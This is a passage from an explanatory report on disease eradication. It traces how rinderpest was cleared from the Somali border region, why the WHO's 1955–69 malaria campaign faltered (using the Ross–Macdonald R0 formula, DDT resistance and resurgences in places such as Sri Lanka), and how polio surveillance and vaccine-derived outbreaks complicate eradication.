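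India had already made a similar change in 1990. Its government set a five-year deadline, encouraged the northern and central states to end vaccination, and vaccinated intensively for two years in the south, where the virus persisted. India's last case was in 1995. From 1999, FAO's global programme extended the Ethiopian approach to Sudan, Pakistan, the Arabian Peninsula and East Africa, according to *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a paper on a related disease of sheep and goats.

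In its paper on Sudan, FAO says that where the virus persists in this way, eradication "only really commences once mass vaccination is abandoned." But FAO also acknowledges that routine campaigns interrupted transmission in many countries. Without them, there would have been far more than a few pockets to target. Pakistan eliminated rinderpest without a mass campaign, and Njeumi and colleagues admit that the reason is hard to identify.

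### The Somali herds

The last pocket of rinderpest was in the grazing lands where southern Somalia meets north-eastern Kenya and south-eastern Ethiopia. If the R0 estimates are right, vaccinators there needed to immunise less than half of the cattle to stop the mild strain, and their main difficulty was finding it.

The strain survived in yearling cattle. Antibodies from their mothers protected calves at first, but they could catch the virus once that protection faded. Most became only mildly ill, so herders and vets had little to notice. Rossiter and James (1989), in *An Epidemiological Model of Rinderpest. II*, had already concluded that vets in areas of constant infection would find more cases by checking cattle for mouth sores than by looking for diarrhoea or unusual numbers of deaths. The disease was also harder to detect because two or three quiet years could easily pass between outbreaks.

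Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and looters stripped its public institutions, including the veterinary services. Herds moved across three countries, and armed conflict made it dangerous to follow them. Manmohan Bogal, who worked for the aid organisation Terra Nuova, was killed in 1999 while supervising rinderpest vaccination in the Gedo region.

For the first six years of the Pan African campaign, its officials did not know that the virus was still in southern Somalia. In 1993 refugees' cattle apparently carried it into eastern Kenya, which officials believed to be free of rinderpest. The cattle showed no clear signs of disease, but many wild animals died. Njeumi and colleagues cite estimates of more than 29,000 buffalo, 7,000 giraffes and 3,000 eland, a large antelope. Investigators at first suspected that the virus had come from southern Sudan, but genetic tests on samples from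 Tsavo National Park showed a different lineage, and they turned their suspicion to the Somali border.

The African campaign's managers decided to eradicate the strain even though it did little harm to cattle, because mild strains could become virulent again. Somali herders' accounts supported that concern, suggesting that mild and more severe forms alternated in the area every five or six years.

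### Why buffalo were not a reservoir

The deaths in Kenya raised the possibility that wild buffalo could sustain rinderpest without cattle, in which case vaccinating every cow in Africa would not have eradicated it. But wild herds were evidently too small or too scattered to sustain the virus indefinitely, and outbreaks in them died out unless cattle reinfected them. Buffalo that caught the virus either died or became immune, so it could persist only if enough susceptible calves were born to replace them. In Rossiter and James's simulations, the virus lasted longer in larger populations.

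Blood tests supported this explanation. Researchers collected more than 5,000 samples from wild animals in seven African countries, mainly in 1999 and 2000. An expert panel found no evidence of recent spread beyond southern Sudan and the Somali area, where cattle were already suspected of carrying the virus. Some of the tests were unreliable, but the results agreed with what vets had found in livestock.

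Buffalo and antelope therefore helped searchers find infected cattle nearby, because the wild animals fell visibly ill from a strain that caused barely noticeable signs in cattle. The Los Angeles Times' *Rinderpest officially eradicated* (2011) reported that the last known outbreak was in wild buffalo in Kenya in 2001.

### Stopping vaccination to expose the virus

Vaccination suppressed outbreaks, but it also made blood tests hard to interpret, because the tests could show that an animal had antibodies against rinderpest but not whether they came from the vaccine or from an infection. In 1989 experts convened by WOAH proposed that a country that had seen no disease for two years should stop vaccinating, declare itself provisionally free, and then search for the virus for several years. Antibodies in unvaccinated cattle would be a sign of hidden infection, although calves could also have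 them from their mothers.

Stopping vaccination was risky because any remaining virus would meet more susceptible cattle every year. Governments in West Africa therefore kept vaccinating for years after their last outbreaks, which delayed the evidence that the virus had gone. India stopped vaccinating in its northern and central states before tests confirmed they were clear. Joint Project 15 had also left herds unprotected, but without an adequate system for finding the virus when it began to spread.

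The campaign gave its last vaccinations in southern Sudan in June 2002 and removed all remaining vaccine from the area. Vaccination was popular, so staff had to explain to herders why it was ending and why they should report suspicious illness quickly. The campaign offered $500 for a confirmed outbreak, but every reported outbreak turned out to be another disease. Two annual surveys each tested more than 8,000 cattle from over 300 herds. If one herd in 100 had been infected, a random sample of 300 herds would have had about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing them all, assuming the tests detected every infected herd sampled. Each survey found four animals with antibodies, but follow-up visits traced none of these cases to infection.

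Somalia was harder to survey because nomadic herds do not stay in one place. Terra Nuova and its Somali colleagues chose random map coordinates and sampled cattle there. Between 2002 and 2007 they visited 1,608 sites, collected 28,700 blood samples, and questioned more than 1,300 herders about past disease. WOAH recognised Somalia as free of rinderpest in 2010.

FAO and WOAH declared the world free of rinderpest in 2011, ten years after the last known outbreak. Fourteen known institutions still held material containing the virus when Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues reviewed the remaining stocks in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (2022).

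## Malaria: the worldwide campaign of 1955 to 1969 and its collapse

The smallpox and rinderpest campaigns relied on vaccines, but no malaria vaccine existed in 1955, when the WHO set out to eradicate the disease. Single-celled *Plasmodium* parasites cause malaria, and female *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry them from person to person. The WHO planned to interrupt transmission by killing mosquitoes on the walls of people's houses. If this kept Re below 1 for a few years, infected people would recover or receive treatment, and the parasite could die out even if the mosquitoes survived.

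### The Ross–Macdonald formula

A mosquito picks up the parasite by biting an infected person, and the parasite then has to develop inside the mosquito for a week or more before another bite can pass it on. In the 1950s George Macdonald, a British malariologist, turned this cycle into a formula for R0, extending an earlier model by Ronald Ross. Several versions exist. The one below takes most of its terms from *The Importance of Age Dependent Mortality and the Extrinsic Incubation Period* and adds c, the chance that biting an infected person infects the mosquito:

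R0 = m a² b c pⁿ / (r × −ln p).

Suppose there are ten female mosquitoes per person (m = 10), and each bites people 0.3 times a day (a = 0.3). An infected person then receives three bites a day. If half of those bites infect the mosquito (c = 0.5) and the person stays infectious for 100 days (1/r = 100), the person infects 150 mosquitoes.

Most of these mosquitoes die before the parasite has developed. If each mosquito has a 90% chance of surviving each day (p = 0.9) and the parasite needs ten days (n = 10), only 0.9^10, or 35%, live long enough to transmit it, which leaves about 52 mosquitoes.

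Each of the 52 mosquitoes lives another 1/(−ln p) days on average, or 9.5 days, and bites people about 2.8 times in that period. If half of those bites cause an infection (b = 0.5), each mosquito infects about 1.4 people, and R0 is about 74. The biting rate is squared in the formula because a mosquito has to bite one person to pick up the parasite and another to pass it on.

### Why DDT looked decisive

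Before the 1940s, malaria programmes often drained marshes or killed mosquito larvae. Halving the number of mosquitoes halves R0, so in this example a programme would have to remove nearly 99% of them to bring R0 below 1.

Shortening the lives of adult mosquitoes is much more effective because, as Smith, Smith and Hay (2009) put it, "only old mosquitoes transmit malaria." Many mosquitoes rest on an indoor wall after feeding, and a single spraying with the insecticide DDT kills them there for months. The table shows what happens in the example as daily survival falls. The last column also accounts for fewer adults being alive at any time, assuming new ones emerge at the same rate.

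| Daily survival | Share living ten days | Average life after that | R0, same number of mosquitoes | R0, fewer mosquitoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 9.5 days | 74 | 74 |
| 80% | 11% | 4.5 days | 11 | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 2.8 days | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Raising the daily death rate from 10% to 30% therefore reduces transmission more than removing 99% of the mosquitoes does. *A systematic review of mathematical models of mosquito-borne pathogen transmission* describes the expected effect of reducing adult survival as roughly cubic and that of reducing larval habitat as linear. A later analysis, *Adult vector control, mosquito ecology and malaria transmission*, also found transmission most sensitive to adult deaths, but reported high potential for combining control methods.

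The formula assumes that every mosquito faces the same risk each day, but spraying endangers only those that rest on treated walls. In *Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria* (2007), Smith, McKenzie and colleagues simulated a population with an R0 of 40. Spraying or insecticide-treated nets had to cover everyone to stop transmission, and at a higher R0 even full coverage would not have been enough.

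### R0 in tropical Africa

Smith, McKenzie and their co-authors also estimated R0 for 121 African populations from the number of infectious bites people received and the share who carried the parasite. The estimates ranged from about 1 to more than 3,000, and the median was 115, which implies a critical fraction of 99.1%. A quarter of the estimates were above 815. At that level, a campaign could miss only about one person in 800.

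These figures are rough. When Smith and colleagues adjusted for immunity and related biases, the estimates ranged from below 1 to nearly 11,000, with a median of 86. Around Madang in Papua New Guinea, their method would give an R0 above 500, but an estimate based on antibodies in people of different ages was about 7. Even if the African median were ten times too high, the critical fraction would still be 91%.

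Campaigns could in principle succeed by protecting fewer people, because mosquitoes bite some people far more than others. If a fifth of the people receive four-fifths of the bites, the simulations suggest that protecting the most-bitten 20% is enough at an R0 of 50, compared with 98% if a campaign picks people at random. Nobody has a reliable way to identify the most-bitten people across a whole region.

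Malaria also spreads more slowly than such high R0 values suggest, because a generation takes more than 200 days. In that time, an influenza-like disease with an R0 of 2 and a ten-day generation could double 20 times and cause a million cases. Malaria programmes have longer to respond, but they have to keep working for years to outlast the infections people already carry.

### A campaign with a deadline

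The US Army was the first to use DDT against malaria, during the Second World War. Earlier indoor sprays had to be applied weekly, but DDT only once or twice a year, so teams could cover large rural areas. In parts of Greece, spraying stopped transmission almost completely, and malaria did not necessarily return after it ended.

In 1951, mosquitoes in Greece became the first malaria carriers known to resist DDT. According to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011), supporters of eradication therefore argued that the world had to act before DDT, its best weapon, stopped working. Critics replied that vast areas lacked roads and health services, and that people who lost their immunity during the campaign would be in danger if protection then failed. The WHO's member states approved the campaign by a large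 majority in 1955.

*On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) describes the four phases that the WHO's experts designed for each country.

| Phase | Main work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up a national malaria service | The service is ready to spray |
| Attack | Spray every house in the malarious area, aiming to end transmission by the fourth year | No infected infants, and fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year |
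| Consolidation | Stop general spraying, then find and treat the remaining cases | Three years without a locally acquired case |
| Maintenance | General health services watch for imported cases | Malaria is eradicated worldwide |

Infants were a useful check because an infected baby must have caught the parasite recently. Staff also had to test the blood of at least 5% to 10% of the population each year, because a low case count could otherwise reflect too little testing. The limit of 0.5 cases per 1,000 allowed 5,000 known cases a year in a country of ten million, and the WHO later reduced it to 0.1.

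Experts had first advised countries to intensify the search for cases once there were few enough to manage. Campaign managers wanted something more precise, so the experts supplied numerical indicators and told them to use local judgement too. Managers quickly adopted the indicators as thresholds for moving to the next phase. Nájera and colleagues say that by the mid-1950s there was wide experience of spraying, but nobody had a clear idea how to organise surveillance to detect the last cases.

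### Where malaria disappeared

By the end of 1970 the WHO had certified malaria eradication in Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, the United States, Taiwan, Jamaica and several smaller islands. Cuba, Portugal and Yugoslavia followed in 1973. In India, annual cases fell from an estimated 100 million in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965.

The campaign was only partly responsible for malaria's retreat. Most of the territory it cleared already had effective control programmes, and the certified countries had not been highly malarious, except in some local areas. *A sticky situation*, a study of why elimination has lasted, attributes most of the retreat to the campaign or to other changes in the same period, such as economic development. Their effects are hard to separate because richer countries could also run better campaigns.

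### Resistance and hidden infections

Mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, whereas neither smallpox nor rinderpest evolved a way around its vaccine. If one mosquito in 10,000 were resistant, and resistant mosquitoes left twice as many surviving offspring as others under spraying, they would make up half the population after about 13 generations. The widespread use of DDT against farm and household pests strengthened selection for resistance by exposing many more mosquitoes to it.

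Resistance is another reason to finish a campaign quickly, since each spraying favours the mosquitoes it cannot kill. Managers could change insecticides, though the alternatives cost more. In 1960 a programme in Nicaragua was short of money and faced resistance to both DDT and another insecticide, dieldrin. Malaria returned to its original level.

Some mosquitoes survived without any chemical resistance. Spraying walls does little against a mosquito that bites or rests outdoors, and by the mid-1960s researchers had confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding contact with the insecticide. The parasite was also evolving resistance to chloroquine, the main malaria drug. Doctors reported treatment failures in Venezuela and Thailand in the late 1950s, and other researchers confirmed resistance in 1960. The campaign's leaders gave this little weight because they expected spraying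 to end transmission by itself.

The parasite could also survive inside people after the spraying ended. Where malaria is common, repeated infections give people partial immunity, so many carry *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest species, without feeling ill. Health workers who tested only people with fevers would miss them. *Plasmodium vivax* has a dormant stage in the liver and can cause a relapse months or years after the first illness. Most drugs clear it from the blood but leave the liver stage alive. In 2014, Karunaweera and colleagues reported that the only treatment that prevented relapses was a 14-day course of primaquine, and that getting every patient to finish it was difficult.

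Tropical Africa had the highest R0 values and the weakest health services. Opponents had pointed out in 1955 that nobody knew how to eliminate malaria there, and the campaign left out much of the region from the start. In 1962 the WHO began a "pre-eradication" programme, mainly in Africa, to build the health services that surveillance would need, but it had no model of how extensive those services had to be.

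The campaign's organisation made it slow to respond to these problems. Its leaders assumed they already knew all they needed to, so they treated research as superfluous and discouraged local changes to the plan. They dropped marsh drainage and other older methods, and trained new staff instead of using experienced malariologists, who might have altered the strategy. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of the WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the WHO's member states accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the near future and should return to control, though they kept eradication as the ultimate goal.

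### Sri Lanka, 1963–69

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was one of the campaign's best prospects. It had only one main malaria-carrying mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, a fairly inefficient carrier that usually rested indoors after feeding. As an island, the country was less exposed to mosquitoes from abroad. The post delivered blood samples from anywhere in the country to the central laboratory within a day.

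An epidemic in 1934 and 1935 had killed about 80,000 people, and there were 2.8 million cases in 1946, soon after DDT spraying began. When the eradication programme started in 1958, malaria was already well under control, so the government skipped the preparation phase. Staff tested a fifth of the country's infants in 1960 and found none infected. In 1963 they recorded only 17 cases, 11 of them caught abroad.

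The government stopped spraying in April 1963, except around jungle areas. This followed the WHO's plan, and the 17 known cases in a population of more than ten million were far below its limit. New infections appeared within months. Teams resumed spraying in the affected places, but cases kept rising. Surveillance had weakened, and staff failed to react to four years of deterioration, even though they knew epidemics came periodically. People were also moving into malarious areas to mine and farm. According to *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*, an outbreak of *P. vivax* in two places in 1967 set off the national epidemic.

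*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) gives 150 cases for 1964 and 538,000 for 1969. If both figures were complete, cases would have doubled about every five months. But surveillance was missing infections in 1964, so the true number that year was probably higher and growth may have been slower.

DDT resistance did not start the epidemic. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* reports that official tests in 1967 and 1968 still found DDT effective against Sri Lanka's mosquitoes, and that four centres first detected resistance at the start of 1969. Resistance later made recovery harder. Sri Lanka switched entirely to another insecticide, malathion, in 1977, but cases rose again in the 1980s.

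Sri Lanka eventually eliminated malaria with a broader programme that combined more selective mosquito control with early diagnosis and treatment, including of people without symptoms. It has recorded no locally acquired cases since November 2012, and the WHO certified it malaria-free in 2016. It was still free of local transmission ten years later, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka marks decade as malaria-free country* (2026).

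### Garki and the 75 resurgences

Researchers at Garki in northern Nigeria tested how far indoor spraying and preventive drugs together could reduce malaria where transmission was very intense. The share of people carrying the parasite fell from about 50% to less than 5%, then quickly returned to about 50% after the trial ended in the mid-1970s. The treatments had suppressed malaria without changing the conditions that made R0 so high, so keeping infections that low would have required continuous spraying and medication.

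Similar reversals happened elsewhere. In Zanzibar, a spraying programme reduced the share of people infected from 76% in 1957 to below 5% in 1967. Zanzibar's ruler then suspended the programme because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof", and by 1973 the share on the main island was 54%. In western Kenya, a local government became responsible for funding spraying in 1957. Spraying stopped because it would have cost as much as the district's whole health budget, and malaria rose sharply within two years. India was more than 30% short of insecticide in 1965–66 after American supplies ended, and cases rose from about 100,000 to a peak of six million in 1976.

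Cohen and colleagues searched the literature for every such reversal and found 75, in 61 countries, between the 1930s and the 2000s. They recorded all the causes that earlier researchers had suggested, so one resurgence could count in several categories:

| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Better conditions for transmission, such as migration, new dams or weather | 44 | 59% |
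| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 | 32% |

Programmes weakened most often because they were short of money. Donors sometimes withdrew because malaria had become rare. In Thailand, outside support ended in 1970, after the share of blood tests that found parasites had fallen to 1.7%. Six years later the share was 8%.

The evidence behind these attributions is thin. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes, or 16%, came with detailed analysis, although weakened programmes also accounted for 27 of those 45. The sample also contains only places where control had already reduced malaria, so it leaves out any place where resistance or outdoor-resting mosquitoes had prevented a reduction. The review is good evidence that stopping control early is dangerous, but it cannot show that resistance mattered little to eradication.

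Programmes that eliminated malaria seem to have been much less likely to see it resurge than those that only came close. Cohen and colleagues compared their list with 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria and found later resurgences in only four: Armenia, Mauritius, South Korea and republics of the former Soviet Union. Several of the others, including Taiwan, had conditions that once favoured intense transmission. Economic development and better health services may have since lowered R0, and a traveller who returns with malaria causes few infections if doctors diagnose and treat the case quickly.

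### The mosquito that Brazil removed

Before DDT was available, one campaign exterminated a malaria mosquito across a large mainland area. *Anopheles gambiae*, an African species that spreads malaria very efficiently, reached north-eastern Brazil around 1930 and caused severe epidemics. Fred Soper of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, led a joint campaign with the Brazilian government. Its teams treated breeding pools with Paris green, an arsenic compound that kills larvae, and sprayed buildings and vehicles with pyrethrum, an insecticide made from flowers. By 1940 they had cleared the species from the country.

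Killing larvae reduces R0 only linearly, but that is enough if a campaign can eliminate the mosquitoes. In Brazil this was possible because *A. gambiae* was a recent arrival that still occupied one region and lived close to people. The Atlantic separated Brazil from Africa, so inspectors could concentrate on ships and aircraft. Soper's teams did not eradicate malaria, which native mosquitoes continued to spread.

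*A sticky situation* lists the Brazilian success among the precursors of the worldwide campaign. That success was a poor guide to what would work in tropical Africa, where *A. gambiae* was native to most of the region and could return to any cleared area from the surrounding land. Unlike the Brazilian campaign, the worldwide campaign did not aim to eliminate every mosquito. It abandoned larval control and relied on spraying houses, which could shorten mosquitoes' lives.

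### Malaria now

There were about 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), and 95% of the deaths were in the WHO's African region. Cases rose by about nine million from the year before. The WHO has certified 47 countries and one territory as malaria-free, including Georgia, Suriname and Timor-Leste in 2025.

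Malaria control has achieved a great deal without eradication. The WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) estimates that malaria programmes, probably helped by rising incomes and urbanisation, prevented 2.3 billion cases and 14 million deaths between 2000 and 2024. Twenty-four countries now give children a malaria vaccine. But spending in 2024 was $3.9 billion, less than half the WHO's $9.3 billion target for 2025.

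Resistance is also spreading again. Mosquitoes in 48 countries resist pyrethroids, the insecticides used on most bed nets. At least eight African countries have confirmed or suspected resistance to artemisinin-based drugs, the standard treatment. Some parasites have lost a gene for the protein that common rapid tests detect, so infected people can test negative. *Anopheles stephensi*, a mosquito that thrives in cities and resists many insecticides, has invaded nine African countries.

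Malaria cases can still rise quickly in countries close to elimination. Botswana's cases rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026). Neighbouring Namibia recorded more than 122,000 cases in the first eight months of 2026. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that Namibia's previous spraying campaign had reached only about 40% of the households it aimed to cover, against a WHO target of 85%.

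## Polio: a virus that mostly spreads without symptoms

Malaria programmes struggled to find carriers who did not feel ill. The problem is more extreme for polio campaigns, because most people who catch poliovirus have no symptoms or only a brief flu-like illness. According to WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)*, the virus multiplies in the intestine and spreads mainly through traces of faeces. In a small minority of infections, mostly in young children, it invades the nervous system and causes paralysis.

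Poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one does not protect against the others, so the campaign has to eradicate all three. The virus has no animal reservoir, and an effective vaccine costs very little. In 1988 the WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. They have since reduced cases of wild polio by more than 99%, but the virus still spreads in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and strains descended from the vaccine cause outbreaks in Africa.

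### What a year without a case proves

Wild type 1 paralyses about one in every 200 people it infects. An outbreak of 600 infections would therefore paralyse three people on average, but the probability that it paralyses nobody is

(1 − 1/200)^600 = 0.995^600 ≈ 5%.

A health officer who has seen no paralysed children can be fairly sure that the district has not had 600 recent infections, but can't rule out 100, because an outbreak of that size would paralyse no children 61% of the time. The table shows how long the virus can spread undetected if it infects a steady number of people each week and doctors recognise every case of paralysis.

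| New infections per week | Chance of no case in three months | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 59% | 21% |
| 10 | 52% | 7% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 4% | almost zero | almost zero |

A year without a case is weak evidence that no small chain of infection remains. If surveillance found only half of the paralysed children, the 7% in the table would rise to 27%. As with empty traps, the officer also has to consider how likely the virus was to be there already. The WHO requires at least three years without wild virus, with good surveillance throughout, before it certifies a whole region as free of wild polio.

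Wild type 2 was even harder to detect because it paralysed only about one in 2,000 people it infected. At that rate, there is a 5% chance that about 6,000 infections would cause no paralysis.

Silent infection also rules out the method that contained smallpox, which was to vaccinate the people around each case. By the time polio paralyses the first child, about 200 people on average have caught the virus, and many of them may live far away. Vaccinating only the child's neighbours would miss most of the outbreak, so polio programmes vaccinate every young child in a province or a whole country, usually several times.

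Nigeria detected no wild polio in 2015, and officials expected to certify Africa free of it by 2017. But surveillance barely existed in areas controlled by insurgents, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. In August 2016 health workers found new cases. Genetic sequencing linked them to a strain last seen in the area in 2011, so the virus had apparently spread undetected for about five years. The WHO certified its African region free of wild polio in August 2020.

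### Looking for paralysis and testing sewage

The older of the two surveillance systems looks for acute flaccid paralysis, the sudden onset of weak, floppy limbs. Health workers report every child under 15 who develops it, whatever the suspected cause, and send stool samples to a laboratory. Other conditions cause the same symptom at a fairly steady rate, so supervisors can use that rate to check how well the search is working. According to *Ethiopia towards polio eradication*, a programme should find at least two non-polio cases a year per 100,000 children and collect adequate stool samples from at least 80% of patients. If a large district reports no paralysis, its health workers are probably not looking for it, just as smallpox searchers who found too little chickenpox had probably missed people.

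This system cannot detect infections that do not cause paralysis, and it sometimes misses paralytic cases too. Amu TV (2026) reports two cases that year, one in Afghanistan and one in Pakistan, in which the patients tested negative. Health workers confirmed polio only because the patients' contacts were carrying the virus. The system is also easy to disrupt. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, testing for acute flaccid paralysis fell by 34% worldwide and 46% in Africa.

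The second system tests sewage. Infected people excrete the virus for several weeks whether or not they feel ill, so one sample from a drain can reveal infection among thousands of residents. In 2013, sewage tests in Israel found wild type 1 poliovirus spreading. It had paralysed nobody, so a search for paralysed children would probably have missed the outbreak. Nearly all Israeli children had received the injected vaccine, which prevents paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from multiplying in the gut.

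Sewage testing covers only people whose waste reaches a sampled drain, so it works best in cities and worst among nomads and in villages without sewers. A positive sample does not identify who is infected, and testing can miss the virus if few people upstream are excreting it that day. Sequencing a detected virus helps estimate how long it has been spreading unnoticed. The part of the genome that laboratories usually compare changes by about 1% a year, so a 3% difference from the closest known relative probably means about three years of undetected spread.

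Both systems also depend on getting samples to a laboratory. At the end of December 2025, the WHO listed nine Afghan cases for the year, but a border closure had stopped sample shipments since October. In early 2026, the Polio IHR Emergency Committee (2026), a panel that advises the WHO on international spread, warned that results from the backlog could change its assessment. By the end of March, the WHO listed 21 Afghan cases for 2025, more than twice the December count.

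### From 350,000 cases to a few dozen

In 1988 there were more than 350,000 polio cases in 125 countries. By 2000 there were fewer than 3,500 cases and only 20 countries where the virus spread continuously, according to *Updates on the polio surveillance action plan's key performance indicators*. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, organised most of the eradication work. Laboratories last detected wild poliovirus type 2 in India in 1999 and type 3 in Nigeria in 2012. An international commission certified wild type 2 as eradicated in 2015 and wild type 3 in 2019.

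India's last case of wild polio was in 2011. Its northern states had been among the hardest places to stop the virus, with crowded housing, poor sanitation and an R0 that was probably above 10. The oral vaccine also worked unusually badly there. Epidemiologists estimated that one dose of the original three-type vaccine protected about 9% of children in Uttar Pradesh against type 1. If each dose works independently, ten doses protect 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%, of children, far below the more than 90% who must be immune to stop transmission when R0 is above 10.

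In 2005 India introduced a vaccine against type 1 alone, which protected about 30% of children per dose, so ten doses would protect 97%. Vaccinators went house to house many times a year and followed migrant families to railway stations and building sites. India could now exceed the critical fraction, although that fraction was no lower than before.

Pakistan and Afghanistan have never stopped wild type 1. Their recent cases have risen and fallen sharply:

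| Year | Pakistan | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 4 |
| 2022 | 20 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 74 | 25 |
| 2025 | 31 | 21 |
| 2026, to 24 October | 6 | 42 |

The 2026 figures in The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) add up to 48 wild cases, compared with 52 in all of 2025. Pakistan's cases fell steeply while Afghanistan's doubled, so the total changed little.

With one person paralysed per 200 infections, 48 cases imply around 10,000 infections, and more if surveillance missed some patients. A low case count can also be misleading. In 2023 the two countries had 12 cases between them. The Independent Monitoring Board reviews the campaign for GPEI, and its *24th IMB Report* (2025) describes a "disturbing resurgence" the following year, including in parts of Pakistan that had seemed clear. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the board concluded that Pakistan's apparent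 progress between 2021 and 2023 was probably a by-product of measures against COVID-19.

### How the oral vaccine can start an outbreak

The first polio vaccine, developed by Jonas Salk and licensed in 1955, contains killed virus and has to be injected. Albert Sabin's oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus and produces strong immunity in the intestine, where the virus multiplies. *The Last Mile in Polio Eradication* describes the oral vaccine as necessary for eradication because this immunity blocks transmission. The oral vaccine is also cheap, and volunteers with little training can give it as drops.

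A child who swallows the drops has a mild infection and excretes vaccine virus for several weeks. Other children can catch it, which immunises some of those whom vaccinators missed. But if too many children lack immunity, the vaccine virus can regain its strength as it spreads:

1. The virus mutates as it copies itself in the child's intestine. Only a few mutations keep the vaccine strain weak, and some of them often reverse within weeks.
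2. The child infects others. Where nearly everyone is immune, Re is below 1 and the chain soon dies out.
3. Where many children are unprotected, the chain continues. Every infection gives the virus more chances to mutate or exchange genetic material with related gut viruses.
4. After a year or more of spread, the virus can paralyse people and pass between them much as a wild strain does.

Scientists call such a strain a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. Thorough vaccination prevents these outbreaks, so they result less from the oral vaccine itself than from using it where coverage is poor. Even so, the campaign's main tool can start new outbreaks of the disease it is meant to eradicate, a risk that poisoning rats on an island does not carry.

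### The withdrawal of type 2

By 2015 the type 2 part of the oral vaccine was doing more harm than good in most countries. Nobody had found wild type 2 since 1999, yet the type 2 vaccine strain caused more than 90% of recent cases of vaccine-derived polio. In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3.

Health officials call this "the switch". It had to happen everywhere within about two weeks, because a country that kept using the type 2 oral vaccine could have exported the vaccine virus to neighbours whose immunity was falling. GPEI planned to raise immunity beforehand with extra vaccination rounds and add at least one injected dose to routine immunisation. It also kept a stockpile of the type 2 vaccine for emergencies. Its planners expected a few outbreaks soon after the switch and then none.

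The preparations fell short. Type 2 strains were already spreading undetected in places such as northern Nigeria. Manufacturers could not supply enough injected vaccine, so many infants missed it. Those who received it gained little intestinal immunity. *Sustained Immune Persistence Five Years Post-Completion of Four-Dose sIPV Vaccination* notes that type 2 immunity fell especially among infants born after the switch. Every year's births added more unprotected children, much as new calves had lowered the immunity of African cattle herds after the first rinderpest campaign.

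The only vaccine that could stop transmission in these outbreaks was the type 2 oral vaccine that had caused them. Teams could end an outbreak if they reached most children quickly, but when they reached too few, or when the vaccine virus spread into neighbouring districts, the response sometimes started another outbreak.

In 2024 a draft evaluation commissioned by GPEI concluded that the switch was "an unqualified failure". It found that type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children since 2016 and that responding to them had cost more than $1.8 billion. It attributed the failure to existing type 2 outbreaks that had not been stopped before the switch, and to responses that were too slow and too small.

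These findings are a stronger criticism of how GPEI carried out the withdrawal than of the reasoning behind it. If countries had kept using the type 2 vaccine, outbreaks would have continued where coverage was poor, although more children there would have been immune. Before the switch, type 2 outbreaks paralysed a few dozen children in a typical year, far fewer than in most years since. Countries with high coverage made the same change without trouble.

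### A more stable vaccine

Virologists have since altered the genome of the type 2 vaccine strain so that the virus needs several mutations, rather than one or two, to regain its full strength. Other alterations make it copy itself more accurately and exchange less genetic material with related viruses. Health workers began using the new vaccine against outbreaks in March 2021 and have given more than a billion doses.

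Analysts estimate that a dose of the new vaccine is about 80% less likely than a dose of the old one to start a vaccine-derived outbreak. The remaining risk matters because places with poor coverage need repeated rounds, and five doses of the new vaccine carry about as much risk as one dose of the old. In 2023, laboratories confirmed the first outbreak strains descended from the new vaccine, which were found in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

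*Immunogenicity and Safety of Sabin Strain Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine Booster Dose* reports that vaccine-derived cases of all types fell from 881 in 2022 to 524 in 2023 but occurred across a wider area. Paul (2026) reports in *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* that the WHO recorded 183 poliovirus detections in Africa between January and July 2026, a third fewer than in 2024. Independent assessors also found that Burundi, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, the Republic of Congo and Uganda had stopped their type 2 outbreaks.

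Other countries did worse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 64 type 2 cases in 2026 by 7 October, compared with seven in 2025, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026). South Sudan had 15 vaccine-derived type 1 cases, and the redesigned type 2 vaccine does not protect against type 1. A more stable vaccine reduces new outbreaks, but it cannot stop an existing one if vaccinators miss too many children.

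### Refusal, violence and blocked access

Pakistan held four nationwide vaccination campaigns in the first nine months of 2026, aimed at more than 45 million children, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026). If each campaign missed a random 10% of them, about 4,500 children would miss all four, but if every campaign missed the same 10%, about 4.5 million would. Families who refuse, move often or live in conflict areas are likely to be missed repeatedly. Some parents also persuade vaccinators to mark a child's finger with ink, the usual proof of vaccination, without giving the drops.

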